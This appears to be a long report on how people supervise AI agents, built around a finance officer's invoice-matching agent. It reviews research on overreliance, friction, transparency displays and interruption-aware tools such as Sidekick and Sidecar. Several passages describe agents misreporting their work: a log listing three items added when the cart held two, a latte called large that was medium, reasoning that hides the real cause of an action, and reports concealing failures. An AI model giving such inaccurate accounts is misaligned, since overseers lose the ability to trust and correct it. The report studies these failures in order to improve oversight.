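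Silent defects make this much worse, because an audit is useful only if it would catch them. Suppose the officer catches silent defects as often as the participants in the programming experiment fixed them, and 5% of her agent's drafts contain one. She will find defects in about 2% of the drafts and conclude that they occur less than half as often as they do. She counts the drafts whose defects she missed as sound, so a longer record will only make her more confident in the wrong figure.

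The formula also assumes that a person is more likely to find the error the longer they check. This is false for someone who keeps rerunning an example with no refunds.

Training could make silent defects a larger share of the errors that remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback favours work that appears correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that human review misses. The paper is about research done by AI systems and does not measure this effect, but the argument should apply wherever developers train an agent on people's approval. If the argument is right, a supervisor who finds fewer errors each month can't conclude that the work contains fewer.

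Checking less is reasonable when errors do little harm or will be discovered anyway, as when a supplier might complain about a wrong match. It is much harder to justify when the only evidence that the agent is reliable comes from checks that would have missed its errors.

### Making people think first

Designers can add friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes a person think before going on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several kinds. A supervisor might record her own view before seeing the agent's, or choose whether to see its output at all. Just before she decides, the system might ask her a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the invoice case, this question could lead her to the bank charges. Or, before opening the panel, she could write down which suppliers she expects to have discrepancies. She would probably include the packaging supplier because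 she remembers its letter.

Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Doctors have long used them, for example by following checklists and pausing before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on 199 people taking advice from a simulated AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

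When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no measurable difference to the results. This kind of friction is therefore most worthwhile where accepting one wrong suggestion does much more harm than missing a good one.

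Forcing may not help everyone. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the replacement was right too, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the gain for others was too small to be reliable. In a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, cited in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

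Choosing an ingredient is very different from supervising an agent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. The researchers gave 214 people an AI's step-by-step plans for five writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before making a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

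Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But it was significantly better only than the what-if question, not than the plain button. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the question about assumptions as with the button. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw scores show them doing worse. Perhaps the researchers coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round in the adjusted analysis, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions. As published, the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than none. The plans and drafts were also finished before anyone saw them, so the experiment provides little evidence about friction with an agent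 that is still working.

People may also dislike friction and click through it or switch it off. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants who tried the prompts of Ghosh and colleagues thought the what-if question more helpful, although it had the highest rate of overreliance. So people's preferences are a poor guide to which friction works. However, participants in the forcing experiment liked the system only slightly less with forcing, rating it 3.62 out of 5 on average compared with 3.78, and the difference could be due to chance. That study took about 15 minutes, and people would presumably become less patient over a working day. It makes sense to save friction for decisions like the officer's seventeen emails and not add it to the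 352 exact matches.

### Planted errors and surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. If she misses too many, her employer can give her a break, a different task or more training.

Planted errors could also correct her estimate of the agent's reliability, since they show how much she misses. If she catches four of ten planted errors and finds two real ones in every hundred invoices, the true number is probably nearer five. But this works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the programming experiment, participants fixed the refund defect in nine of twelve tasks, but only one of twelve fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. An employer that planted errors like the refund defect would overestimate how well its supervisors catch errors. Somebody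 also has to remove the planted errors before the work goes out.

A serious objection to monitoring supervisors is that it is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues accept. They also accept that employers could reuse the data to judge supervisors' performance, and they cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. For example, they propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but if the firm judged the officer by her review time, she could increase it by leaving the panel open while she did something else.

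Planted errors are harder to game, because the officer has to find them to score well. But she could still lose a promotion over one bad week. A firm could show the score only to her. That would protect her and let her see when she was missing errors, but the firm couldn't step in if she ignored it.

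## What an agent should show about its work

Planted errors measure how well the officer checks her agent, but they don't make its work easier to check. Ease of checking depends largely on transparency, which is how well an interface lets a person understand an agent's current state, reasons and likely next steps.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out a model of transparency for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows, and worked out what an interface must show to support each one. At the first level, the interface shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. The second level adds the agent's reasons and the constraints it considered. The third covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely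 it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Suppose the officer's panel showed all three levels for the email to the steel supplier, which the agent will send in four minutes.

| Level | What the panel would show |
|---|---|
| State, goals and proposed action | The agent has sent six emails. The next but one will ask the steel supplier about an £8,200 invoice, of which the firm has paid £7,900. The goal is to resolve every difference of £20 or more. |
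| Reasons and constraints | The £300 difference is too large to count as a bank charge, and the agent found no credit note. It took "write to suppliers" as permission to send. |
| Expected outcome and uncertainty | The supplier will probably ask for the remaining £300 or send a corrected invoice. The agent can't see the firm's correspondence, so it doesn't know whether anyone is already discussing the difference. |

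Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues think an interface can sometimes leave one out. When time is short, a person may only need to know what the agent proposes and what is likely to happen as a result. The officer could stop the email on that basis. Afterwards, she would want the agent's reasons, so that she could find out which other emails were based on the same reading of her request. The last entry is probably the most useful to her, because she knows about the negotiation and the panel shows that the agent doesn't.

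Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to raise trust, since people should trust an agent less if a display shows that it is unreliable. The aim is calibrated reliance, where people accept good suggestions and override bad ones, so a test of a display has to count both. A display that led people to accept every suggestion would do well in any experiment where the agent was usually right.

### Experiments with the model

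More information takes longer to read, and Chen and colleagues expected it to add to people's workload. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this with people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice, and the person gave the orders. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Someone who always took its first choice would have been right in about 15 of the 24 missions.

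People performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found that the benefits of transparency came with more work and slower responses.

The agent's mistakes in this experiment resemble the email to the steel supplier, since in both cases the agent didn't take the deciding fact into account. But the participants had two plans to compare and the agent waited for their decision, whereas the officer's agent takes hundreds of steps without waiting. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because an agent that is wrong three times in eight may not deserve more trust. People may have performed better because they recognised more of its good plans, more of its bad plans, or both.

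Other research is mostly favourable. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation by Koen van de Merwe, systematically reviews earlier experiments and finds promising effects on awareness and performance without extra workload. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then had 34 ships' navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation reports effects on awareness and task performance in this setting, but none on workload. However, at least one military experiment with the same three levels found no significant difference in awareness.

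People may not enjoy seeing an agent's uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that, in tests, people managing unmanned vehicles performed better when their display showed uncertainty, although the display seemed less usable. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. Neither result is a good reason to hide uncertainty, since people can make better decisions with a display they like less.

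### Three studies of a web agent

The record of an hour's work on the web is too long to fit on one screen, unlike a recommended plan for a vehicle. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check such a record, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its record, or trace, includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. People can also edit the agent's plan and approve some of its actions, but the studies were mainly about whether they could find its errors.

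The first study had participants give the agent three tasks at once, to encourage them to divide their attention as they might at work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Of the 12 attempts that participants completed with the agent, 10 gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

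The agent had made other choices that affected the total. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different solution (the average price, the highest, or the weekend price). The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

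The aquarium task was harder than the others, so its failure rate shouldn't be taken as typical. People working with the agent failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza and five of ten attempts to list recipes. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the section with the recipes it needed.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions behind the answer and the requirements it had to meet, with a box beside each requirement that was ticked if the agent had met it. Participants judged finished answers and could always open the full trace.

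| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification but also spent the longest on it. The difference between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23, and each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder errors. On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four options, but those asked which was best for checking ranked it first because of its detail.

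The third study tested an interface that linked the specification to the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the person straight to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and something close to the ordinary trace for the other four.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results typically vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign here means the figure was lower with the new interface.

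People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds without it. Individual times typically varied by about a minute, so the 41-second saving is a standardized effect size (*g*) of −0.65. Accuracy improved only slightly, from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48 (*g* = 0.18). When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

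With so few participants, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the saving in time includes zero, and the one for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so that effect could be negligible or very large. The accuracy result supports the interface less than it appears to, because the published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected when they had only the trace. The new interface may still have helped people find errors sooner.

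Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. Without that check, a display that makes people more confident in wrong answers could do more harm than it did in the study.

### The trouble with a reasonable process

A full trace may contain evidence of an error, but few people will read all of it. In the first Microsoft study, participants complained that the text, plans and screenshots were long and repetitive, and one found it hard to go back after missing a point. The people interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of what people do while they wait for an agent, mostly found traces illegible. But one caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, so traces can help someone who looks at the right moment.

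A summary is short enough to read because it leaves out individual steps, but those steps are where the agent makes mistakes, such as failing to scroll down a page or entering a guess for a missing price. A summary can also lead people to believe a wrong answer. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

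The agent had a reasonable plan for the aquarium task, which was to find the ticket prices, add them up for four visits and compare the total with the cost of annual passes. But the plan could still produce a wrong answer if the agent guessed the child's price badly instead of finding it. So a person who approves of the plan still knows very little about whether the agent carried it out.

Reviewing the process still helps people find faults in the plan. One participant rejected an answer because the task required the agent to check whether the people reviewing a place had children, and it never did. But as agents get better at planning, more of their remaining errors will presumably occur in execution, where a flowchart is least likely to reveal them.

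The opposite approach is to judge only the result. The specification came closest to this, and some participants felt lost with it. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. To address this, the third interface linked each requirement to the steps behind it. People then cited a reasonable process less often as a reason for accepting wrong answers, but some still did. One participant trusted the results because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

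Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), propose, as a hypothesis to test, that an agent vary its level of detail with the time available. In their example, an agent guiding a pilot to a few locations gives the exact position of each. When too many locations arrive at once, it gives the position of the next one and a rough map of where the others are concentrated. This seems sensible for a pilot, who can fly to the next location without knowing exactly where the others are. But the officer's panel already gives a brief overview, "383 of 400 matched", and it hides the price rise. An agent that shortens its account has to choose what to leave out, and it may not know which details matter to the supervisor.

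### Requirements, assumptions and failed searches

A better summary would focus on what could make the result wrong. For the officer, one requirement might be that each payment covers its invoice in full. Only 352 of the 400 invoices would pass, so the panel could no longer show the 31 short payments as ordinary matches.

The panel could then list the agent's main assumptions:

- Shortfalls under £20 are bank charges. This affects 31 invoices, four of them from the same supplier.
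- "Discrepancies" means every difference of £20 or more, including those where the firm has forgotten to pay.
- "Write to suppliers" means send the emails.

She could read this list in less than a minute and correct all three, including the last two, which would be very hard to find in the trace. An agent could ask about each assumption before acting on it, but the Microsoft researchers expect that asking about every small decision would overburden people. A list lets a person see the decisions that weren't important enough to justify an interruption.

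The agent may make an assumption for reasons unrelated to the user. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that users lived in Washington State when it looked up prices at the Seattle Children's Museum, and that they did not when it looked up prices at the aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required residents to tick a box. A user who saw only the two totals would have no reason to suspect that the agent had made opposite assumptions.

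An agent should also show what it searched for and failed to find. The aquarium trace would have been more useful with a prominent note that the agent could not find a child's price. Participants in the second study asked for this information, and one valued the specification most because the other two displays conveyed confidence that the evidence didn't justify. The third interface distinguished between requirements the agent had met, those the evidence contradicted, and those for which it had found too little evidence. The last two call for different responses, since a person can often supply a missing fact but has to reject a contradicted answer.

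Suppose the officer's agent had searched the bank's fee statement for each of the 31 shortfalls and found a matching fee for 27. If the panel said so, she would know exactly which four invoices to open. (An agent that never looked at the fee statement would have no failed search to report, so it should also list the sources it consulted.)

One objection to listing assumptions is that an agent can list only the ones it recognises. Two participants in the third study worried that an interface showing few or no assumptions was leaving something out. A list might also make people trust the agent's work more than they would without one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to people's misplaced confidence. They also wrote the lists by hand, so automatically generated ones could well be worse.

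The evidence that such lists help people catch errors is weak. The specification did best in the second study, but each display was tested with different tasks, and people using the interface built around it caught no more errors in the third. Ghosh and colleagues had people identify an assumption themselves, but their experiment did not show that this worked better than a plain button. The main reason to show assumptions is therefore that a supervisor cannot correct one she doesn't know about. It makes sense to list the assumptions that affect most of the result first, and to leave out the green ticks until somebody has tested whether they mislead people.

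### Running, stopped or waiting

Participants in the second and third Microsoft studies knew that the agent had finished. People working with a live agent can lose track of whether it has finished.

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, asked 14 people to design an agent that would order from a coffee chain's website and then watch it work. They followed the agent closely, but seven lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped, or was waiting for them. One wondered, "Did it already pick and it's waiting for the page to load?"

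Participants had to watch the website and a panel of messages at the same time, and many missed actions that the agent took quickly. One expected a single item at the checkout and found four. Another had switched off the markers that showed where the agent was about to click, and didn't notice it putting four croissants in the cart. Seven paused the agent to catch up, and one watched only the website.

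Showing more text did not solve the problem. One participant first had the agent report as much as possible about each action, but found that it produced "way too much text". Another displayed only the names of the actions, and couldn't work out the agent's strategy or tell whether it was working properly when it went through the menu page by page looking for items with oat milk.

These people were new to the design tool, and some were deliberately not shown information that an ordinary product might show. But they were watching the agent and had a reason to study its behaviour. The officer, who is writing a report, would probably do worse.

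An agent's status is much easier to show than its reasons. The interface could always display one of four labels: working, waiting for you, stopped by an error, or finished. "Waiting for you" should look different from waiting for a web page, because only the first requires the person to act. The officer loses time if she thinks the agent is working when it needs an answer. If she thinks it has paused when it is sending emails, a supplier may receive one she would have stopped. A label in the panel is of little use to people who are busy elsewhere, so they need a different display.

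### Stated reasons and verified changes

A person can follow an agent's account closely and still be wrong about what the agent did. When one of Liang and colleagues' participants asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium one to the cart and described it as large. In the first Microsoft study, the agent's log listed three items as added when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. *Morae* (2025), a paper on agents for people who use screen readers, found that an agent's action history was sometimes wrong about whether a task had succeeded, which is particularly serious for users who can't easily look at the page to check.

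A false account of why an agent acted is harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its behaviour, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A language model produces an explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the process behind the action. One test is to add a hint towards a particular answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out part of the reason for the answer.

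An agent's stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the real one. When the agent attributes the short payments to bank charges, the officer can check whether the bank made those charges, whatever led the agent to accept the payments. But a false reason doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent accepted the payments to raise the number of matches and came up with the explanation afterwards. If the officer ruled out bank charges, the agent might accept the same payments and give another reason. She should therefore check the agent's reasons and be careful about using them to predict its behaviour.

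Changes in the world are easier to verify. A separate program could read the firm's sent-mail folder and accounts, list what had changed, and compare the list with the agent's report. The list could be fairly short, because most of the several thousand lines in the trace record the agent reading files and comparing figures. The officer would see the six emails, with their recipients and times, and the 383 invoices whose status had changed. If the agent reported five emails and the folder held six, the panel could show that difference at the top.

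The new interface in the third Microsoft study lacked this safeguard. Its ticks relied on the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, that requirement still got a green tick. Screenshots gave participants some independent evidence, but they often checked whether the screenshots matched the text, or whether the arithmetic was right, and then missed an error in another part of the task.

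A record of verified changes has a similar limit. It can show that the agent sent an email to the right address, but not that the officer wanted it sent. It may also miss changes in systems that the checking program can't read. A second language model comparing the record with her request could misread "write to suppliers" in the same way as the first. The agent had already reported correctly that the packaging supplier's four payments were each 2% short, and the bank's records would confirm this, but they wouldn't show that the supplier had raised its prices.

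## Keeping track of an agent while doing something else

The finance officer was writing her quarterly report when the agent sent its first six emails, so a label in the agent's panel would not have warned her. Her decision to leave was sensible, since people delegate work like this so they can do something else. But many agents work too slowly to be worth watching and can still go wrong quickly enough that the person returns too late to prevent it.

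### Too long to watch

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* reports interviews with 12 people who use agents every day. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven reported using their phones or social media. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time. One kept missing when a run finished, despite watching for it. People couldn't plan around a wait because they couldn't predict its length; one said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researchers tried predicting it with a language model, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

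Someone who leaves an agent running still has to supervise it, because it may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. People described doing another task while repeatedly checking on the agent.

A supervisor needs different information at each stage of this cycle. While she is away, she mainly needs to know whether she can stay away. If the agent calls her back, she needs to know why, and how long it can wait. When she resumes supervising, she has to work out what has changed and what to do about it. A green light might be enough while she is writing her report, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to stop the agent from sending the next email.

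### What an interruption costs

The officer has two tasks, and each interrupts the other. According to a common theory in interruption research, a goal that people set aside fades from memory unless they rehearse it or something reminds them of it. In three experiments reported in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions, which supports the theory. The evidence for fading covers interruptions of up to a minute, so it doesn't show how much the officer forgets in forty minutes. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) reports that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes harmed reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring, so even a brief question from the agent could set back her report.

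When the agent asks a question also matters. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reasoned that people have more spare mental capacity between tasks than during them, and other experiments have found that interruptions between subtasks are less disruptive. So it would be better for the agent to ask its question when the officer finishes a table than when she is halfway through adding it up. If the agent stops sending emails until she answers, a ten-minute wait only delays the work, but if it keeps sending one every two minutes, five more will go out in that time.

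People can also prepare to resume a task before they leave it. Hodgetts and Jones found that people interrupted while solving a simple puzzle resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and had more difficulty if the visual cues changed while they were away. This is a particular problem with agents, which change the work while the person is away. The officer left a list of unmatched invoices and came back to a list in which 31 short payments looked like ordinary matches. Before leaving, she could write down what she had asked for and what she expected to find, since the agent would not change that note.

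To resume work with an agent, people have to find the right window and remember what they asked for. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to keep line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet. An hour later, the agent says it has finished but has fixed only the preview. The user has to remember asking for both. Existing software can keep an agent running and list its sessions, but these features don't help people remember what the work was for.

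Their own system, Omo, gives each piece of work a fixed place, such as a room in the game Minecraft, in the hope that returning there will remind the person what they meant to do. They have no evidence yet that it helps anyone but themselves, and they cite research in which walking into a new room caused forgetting and going back did not restore the memory. They plan to test Omo against a well-named list of sessions and a stable two-dimensional layout. To pass, participants will have to remember what the work was for, describe what has changed since they left, and give the agent a sensible next instruction. This is a good test because someone who returns quickly but gives the wrong instruction will fail.

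### Sidekick

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a different display for each stage of the work. While the agent runs in the background, a small window stays on top of whatever the person is doing. It shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour.

The window's colour depends on the agent's recent errors. After each action, a model that can read images compares screenshots from before and after. It marks the action as an error if the result doesn't match the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. Most of the errors it marks are actions that changed nothing or had the wrong result. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight. Sidekick also pauses the agent when the window turns red. Chang and colleagues chose these numbers from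 the errors they saw while developing the system.

When the person returns, a spoken summary describes what the agent did, while matching screenshots appear with its actions marked. People can choose a text summary instead. The agent stays paused during the replay so the summary can't go out of date. Afterwards, colours on the screen show which changes are most recent. If the person stays to watch, Sidekick reads out the agent's reasoning and marks each click as it happens.

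Thirty people tested the system by doing arithmetic while an agent copied students' scores into three spreadsheet columns of 16. The researchers had instructed the agent to introduce two random errors after filling each column. A correct arithmetic answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. A correct spreadsheet entry earned three points and a wrong one lost 12. Each person worked for eight sessions of eight minutes, two without the agent and two with each of three displays. The displays were an ordinary chat, a chat with a small window that showed text summaries but never changed colour, and Sidekick.

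| Average per session | Chat | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent on the agent per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People working without the agent scored about 115 in total. With Sidekick, people had better spreadsheet scores and fewer errors than with the text window or plain chat, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They did not switch tasks or monitor the agent measurably more. Their total scores were clearly higher than with the text window, but the lead over plain chat could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). The published averages imply that people scored about five points lower on arithmetic with Sidekick than with chat, though the arithmetic scores did not differ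 reliably. Some people found Sidekick distracting, and one preferred the chat for its simplicity.

Replacing a wrong entry with a correct one was worth 15 points, so 1.2 fewer errors would account for about 18 of the 19.5 points that Sidekick added to the spreadsheet score. The benefit came mostly from fixing errors, and its size depends on the heavy penalty for wrong entries. Chang and colleagues set that penalty at 12 points because people in pilot tests overlooked errors when it was smaller. In ordinary work, where nobody loses points for a missed error, people might not look as carefully.

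The text window did no better than plain chat. One participant thought its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

Sidekick can give the same false reassurance, since the colour depends on which errors the model detects. In the invoice example, the agent planned to mark a short payment as matched, and the screenshot would show that it had. The model would not flag this as an error unless it had information about the price rise. The six emails would also look like successes, because the agent planned to send them, so all six could go out while the window stayed green. The rule also counts only errors in a row, so an agent that fails three times, succeeds once and fails three more times never turns the window yellow.

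We also can't tell how much the colours helped with the planted errors, because Chang and colleagues tested all the features together. An agent that deliberately enters a wrong score achieves its subgoal, so the model may well have classified the action as successful. Twenty-one participants said that the colours made the agent's state clear and helped them step in, but they may have been thinking of times when the agent got stuck. The replay or the thumbnail may have helped more with spotting wrong scores.

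### Giving people a reason to stay

Sidecar, presented in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, is a second chat beside the agent's own, meant to make waiting useful enough that people don't leave. It lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user and suggests directions to explore. People can ask it questions or draft their next request, but it can't alter the agent's work.

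Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. People spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for fragmented attention was 6 without Sidecar and 3 with it, and the median rating for progress made during the wait was 2 without it and 5 with it.

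Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Some of this was thinking that people wanted to do, but suggestions that ran too far ahead added to the load. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but felt caught in a loop, because another suggestion would appear while they were still following up the last one. Another participant got advice about camera speed for a video they hadn't seen yet. Suggestions could also be too detailed. For example, a designer with no coding background got suggestions about an algorithm she had meant to leave to the agent.

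The list of decisions is probably the more valuable part for a supervisor. Six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised that the agent was building the wrong sort of game, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. A similar list might have shown the officer the £20 tolerance within a few minutes.

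The study did not measure whether people caught more errors or produced better work. It compared Sidecar with no support, in a single session, and five people mentioned its novelty as a reason for their interest. Many also paid more attention to the side chat than to the agent's code, so they could have missed anything that Sidecar left out. Keeping someone at the screen is also much easier for a minute than for forty. The officer had a report to finish, and a more interesting panel would have drawn her attention away from it.

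### Designing for brief visits

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) design for a person who is busy elsewhere and visits the agent for a few seconds at a time. On each visit she can describe or revise a goal in words (Delegate), use a ready-made control such as a pause button (Adjust), or read the current state without giving an instruction (Check). The controls keep their meaning and position between visits, so she doesn't have to learn them again.

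The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without activity. Pointing at it opens a card with more information and controls. If the agent needs an answer, its question appears at the edge without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the person reads or dismisses it.

Jin and colleagues have built several examples, including a music player, a pair of clocks and a comparison of share prices, but they report no user study. Mistakes in these examples, such as playing the wrong song for ten minutes, would also do little harm, but a faded label would be a poor warning that a supplier was about to receive a complaint. Jin and colleagues recognise that nobody has settled when an agent should ask for attention, or how prominently. Several reasonable requests can also arrive at once, and this problem grows with the number of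 agents.

They recommend that the interface should show uncertainty when the agent can't establish the current state, which would improve a display like Sidekick's. A coloured window could turn grey when no check has been able to judge the agent's last few decisions, and green only when they have passed an independent check. Hapuarachchi and Edwards also have reason to be cautious about status labels, since Omo's "working" label once stayed up after the agent had finished.

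### Calling only when needed

A system would save a person the most attention by leaving her alone until something needed her. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a system to do this for someone watching four delivery drones. The system estimates where the supervisor has probably looked and, from that, what she believes about each drone. It then chooses which readings to highlight, aiming to keep a total penalty low. Each reading adds the difference between its true value and her belief, multiplied by the reading's importance, and each highlight adds a fixed amount for the attention it takes.

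This approach is appealing because it alerts her to what she doesn't already know. In one simulation, the system removed its highlights once the simulated supervisor had seen both a dangerous wind and a recovered rotor. At other times it failed to highlight critical events, and Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested it with real people. The system also needs the true values. Sensors can detect that a rotor has stopped, but nothing in the firm's accounts shows that the agent has misunderstood a payment.

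An office agent usually has to detect its own problems. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that calls a human after more than three failures in a row, where a failure means taking too many steps on part of a task. Like Sidekick's colours, this rule can catch an agent that is stuck, but an agent that quickly reaches a wrong answer never triggers it.

Language models can also judge when to ask, but they have not been good at it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured information in 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick" pit stops, with no definition of "quick". The agents could question a simulated human who had the missing information. The four models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the information from the start, but 4–24% when they had to notice what was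 missing and ask for it.

These figures understate how well the models noticed gaps, because each task had three to five gaps and an agent had to resolve all of them to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, resolving 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. No model resolved more than 37% of the gaps in the programming tasks. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve this skill. Still, a supervisor can't safely assume that an agent will ask whenever it should.

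A draft is still less likely to be defective if the agent doesn't call its supervisor about it. Suppose that 5% of an agent's drafts contain a defect, and that the agent calls its supervisor for 60% of the defective ones and never raises a false alarm. About 2% of the drafts it doesn't mention are then defective. That is above the 0.85% threshold at which checking became worthwhile in Lijo's example, so the supervisor should still check these drafts, but his formula gives about four and a half minutes for each instead of nine.

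Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the remaining defects are as easy to find as the others. But the remaining defects are the ones the agent failed to recognise, and many will be silent defects. If she takes silence to mean the work is sound, she will stop looking for the errors that only she could find.

Some useful signals don't require the agent to recognise a mistake. A small window could have shown how many emails had gone out, using a count taken directly from the firm's sent-mail folder. When the count changed from zero to one, the officer would have learned that the agent was sending emails rather than drafting them, while sixteen were still unsent.

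## Steering by plans and permissions

With a count of sent emails, the finance officer would have noticed the problem only after one supplier had received a complaint. To stop that email too, she needs a control that works before the agent acts. She can limit what the agent can do (its scope), agree on a plan with it, or require it to ask permission for particular actions. Limits and plans need her attention before she turns to her quarterly report, while permission requests interrupt her as she works on it.

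### The controls in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft web agent whose traces people checked in the studies described earlier, has all three controls. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work.

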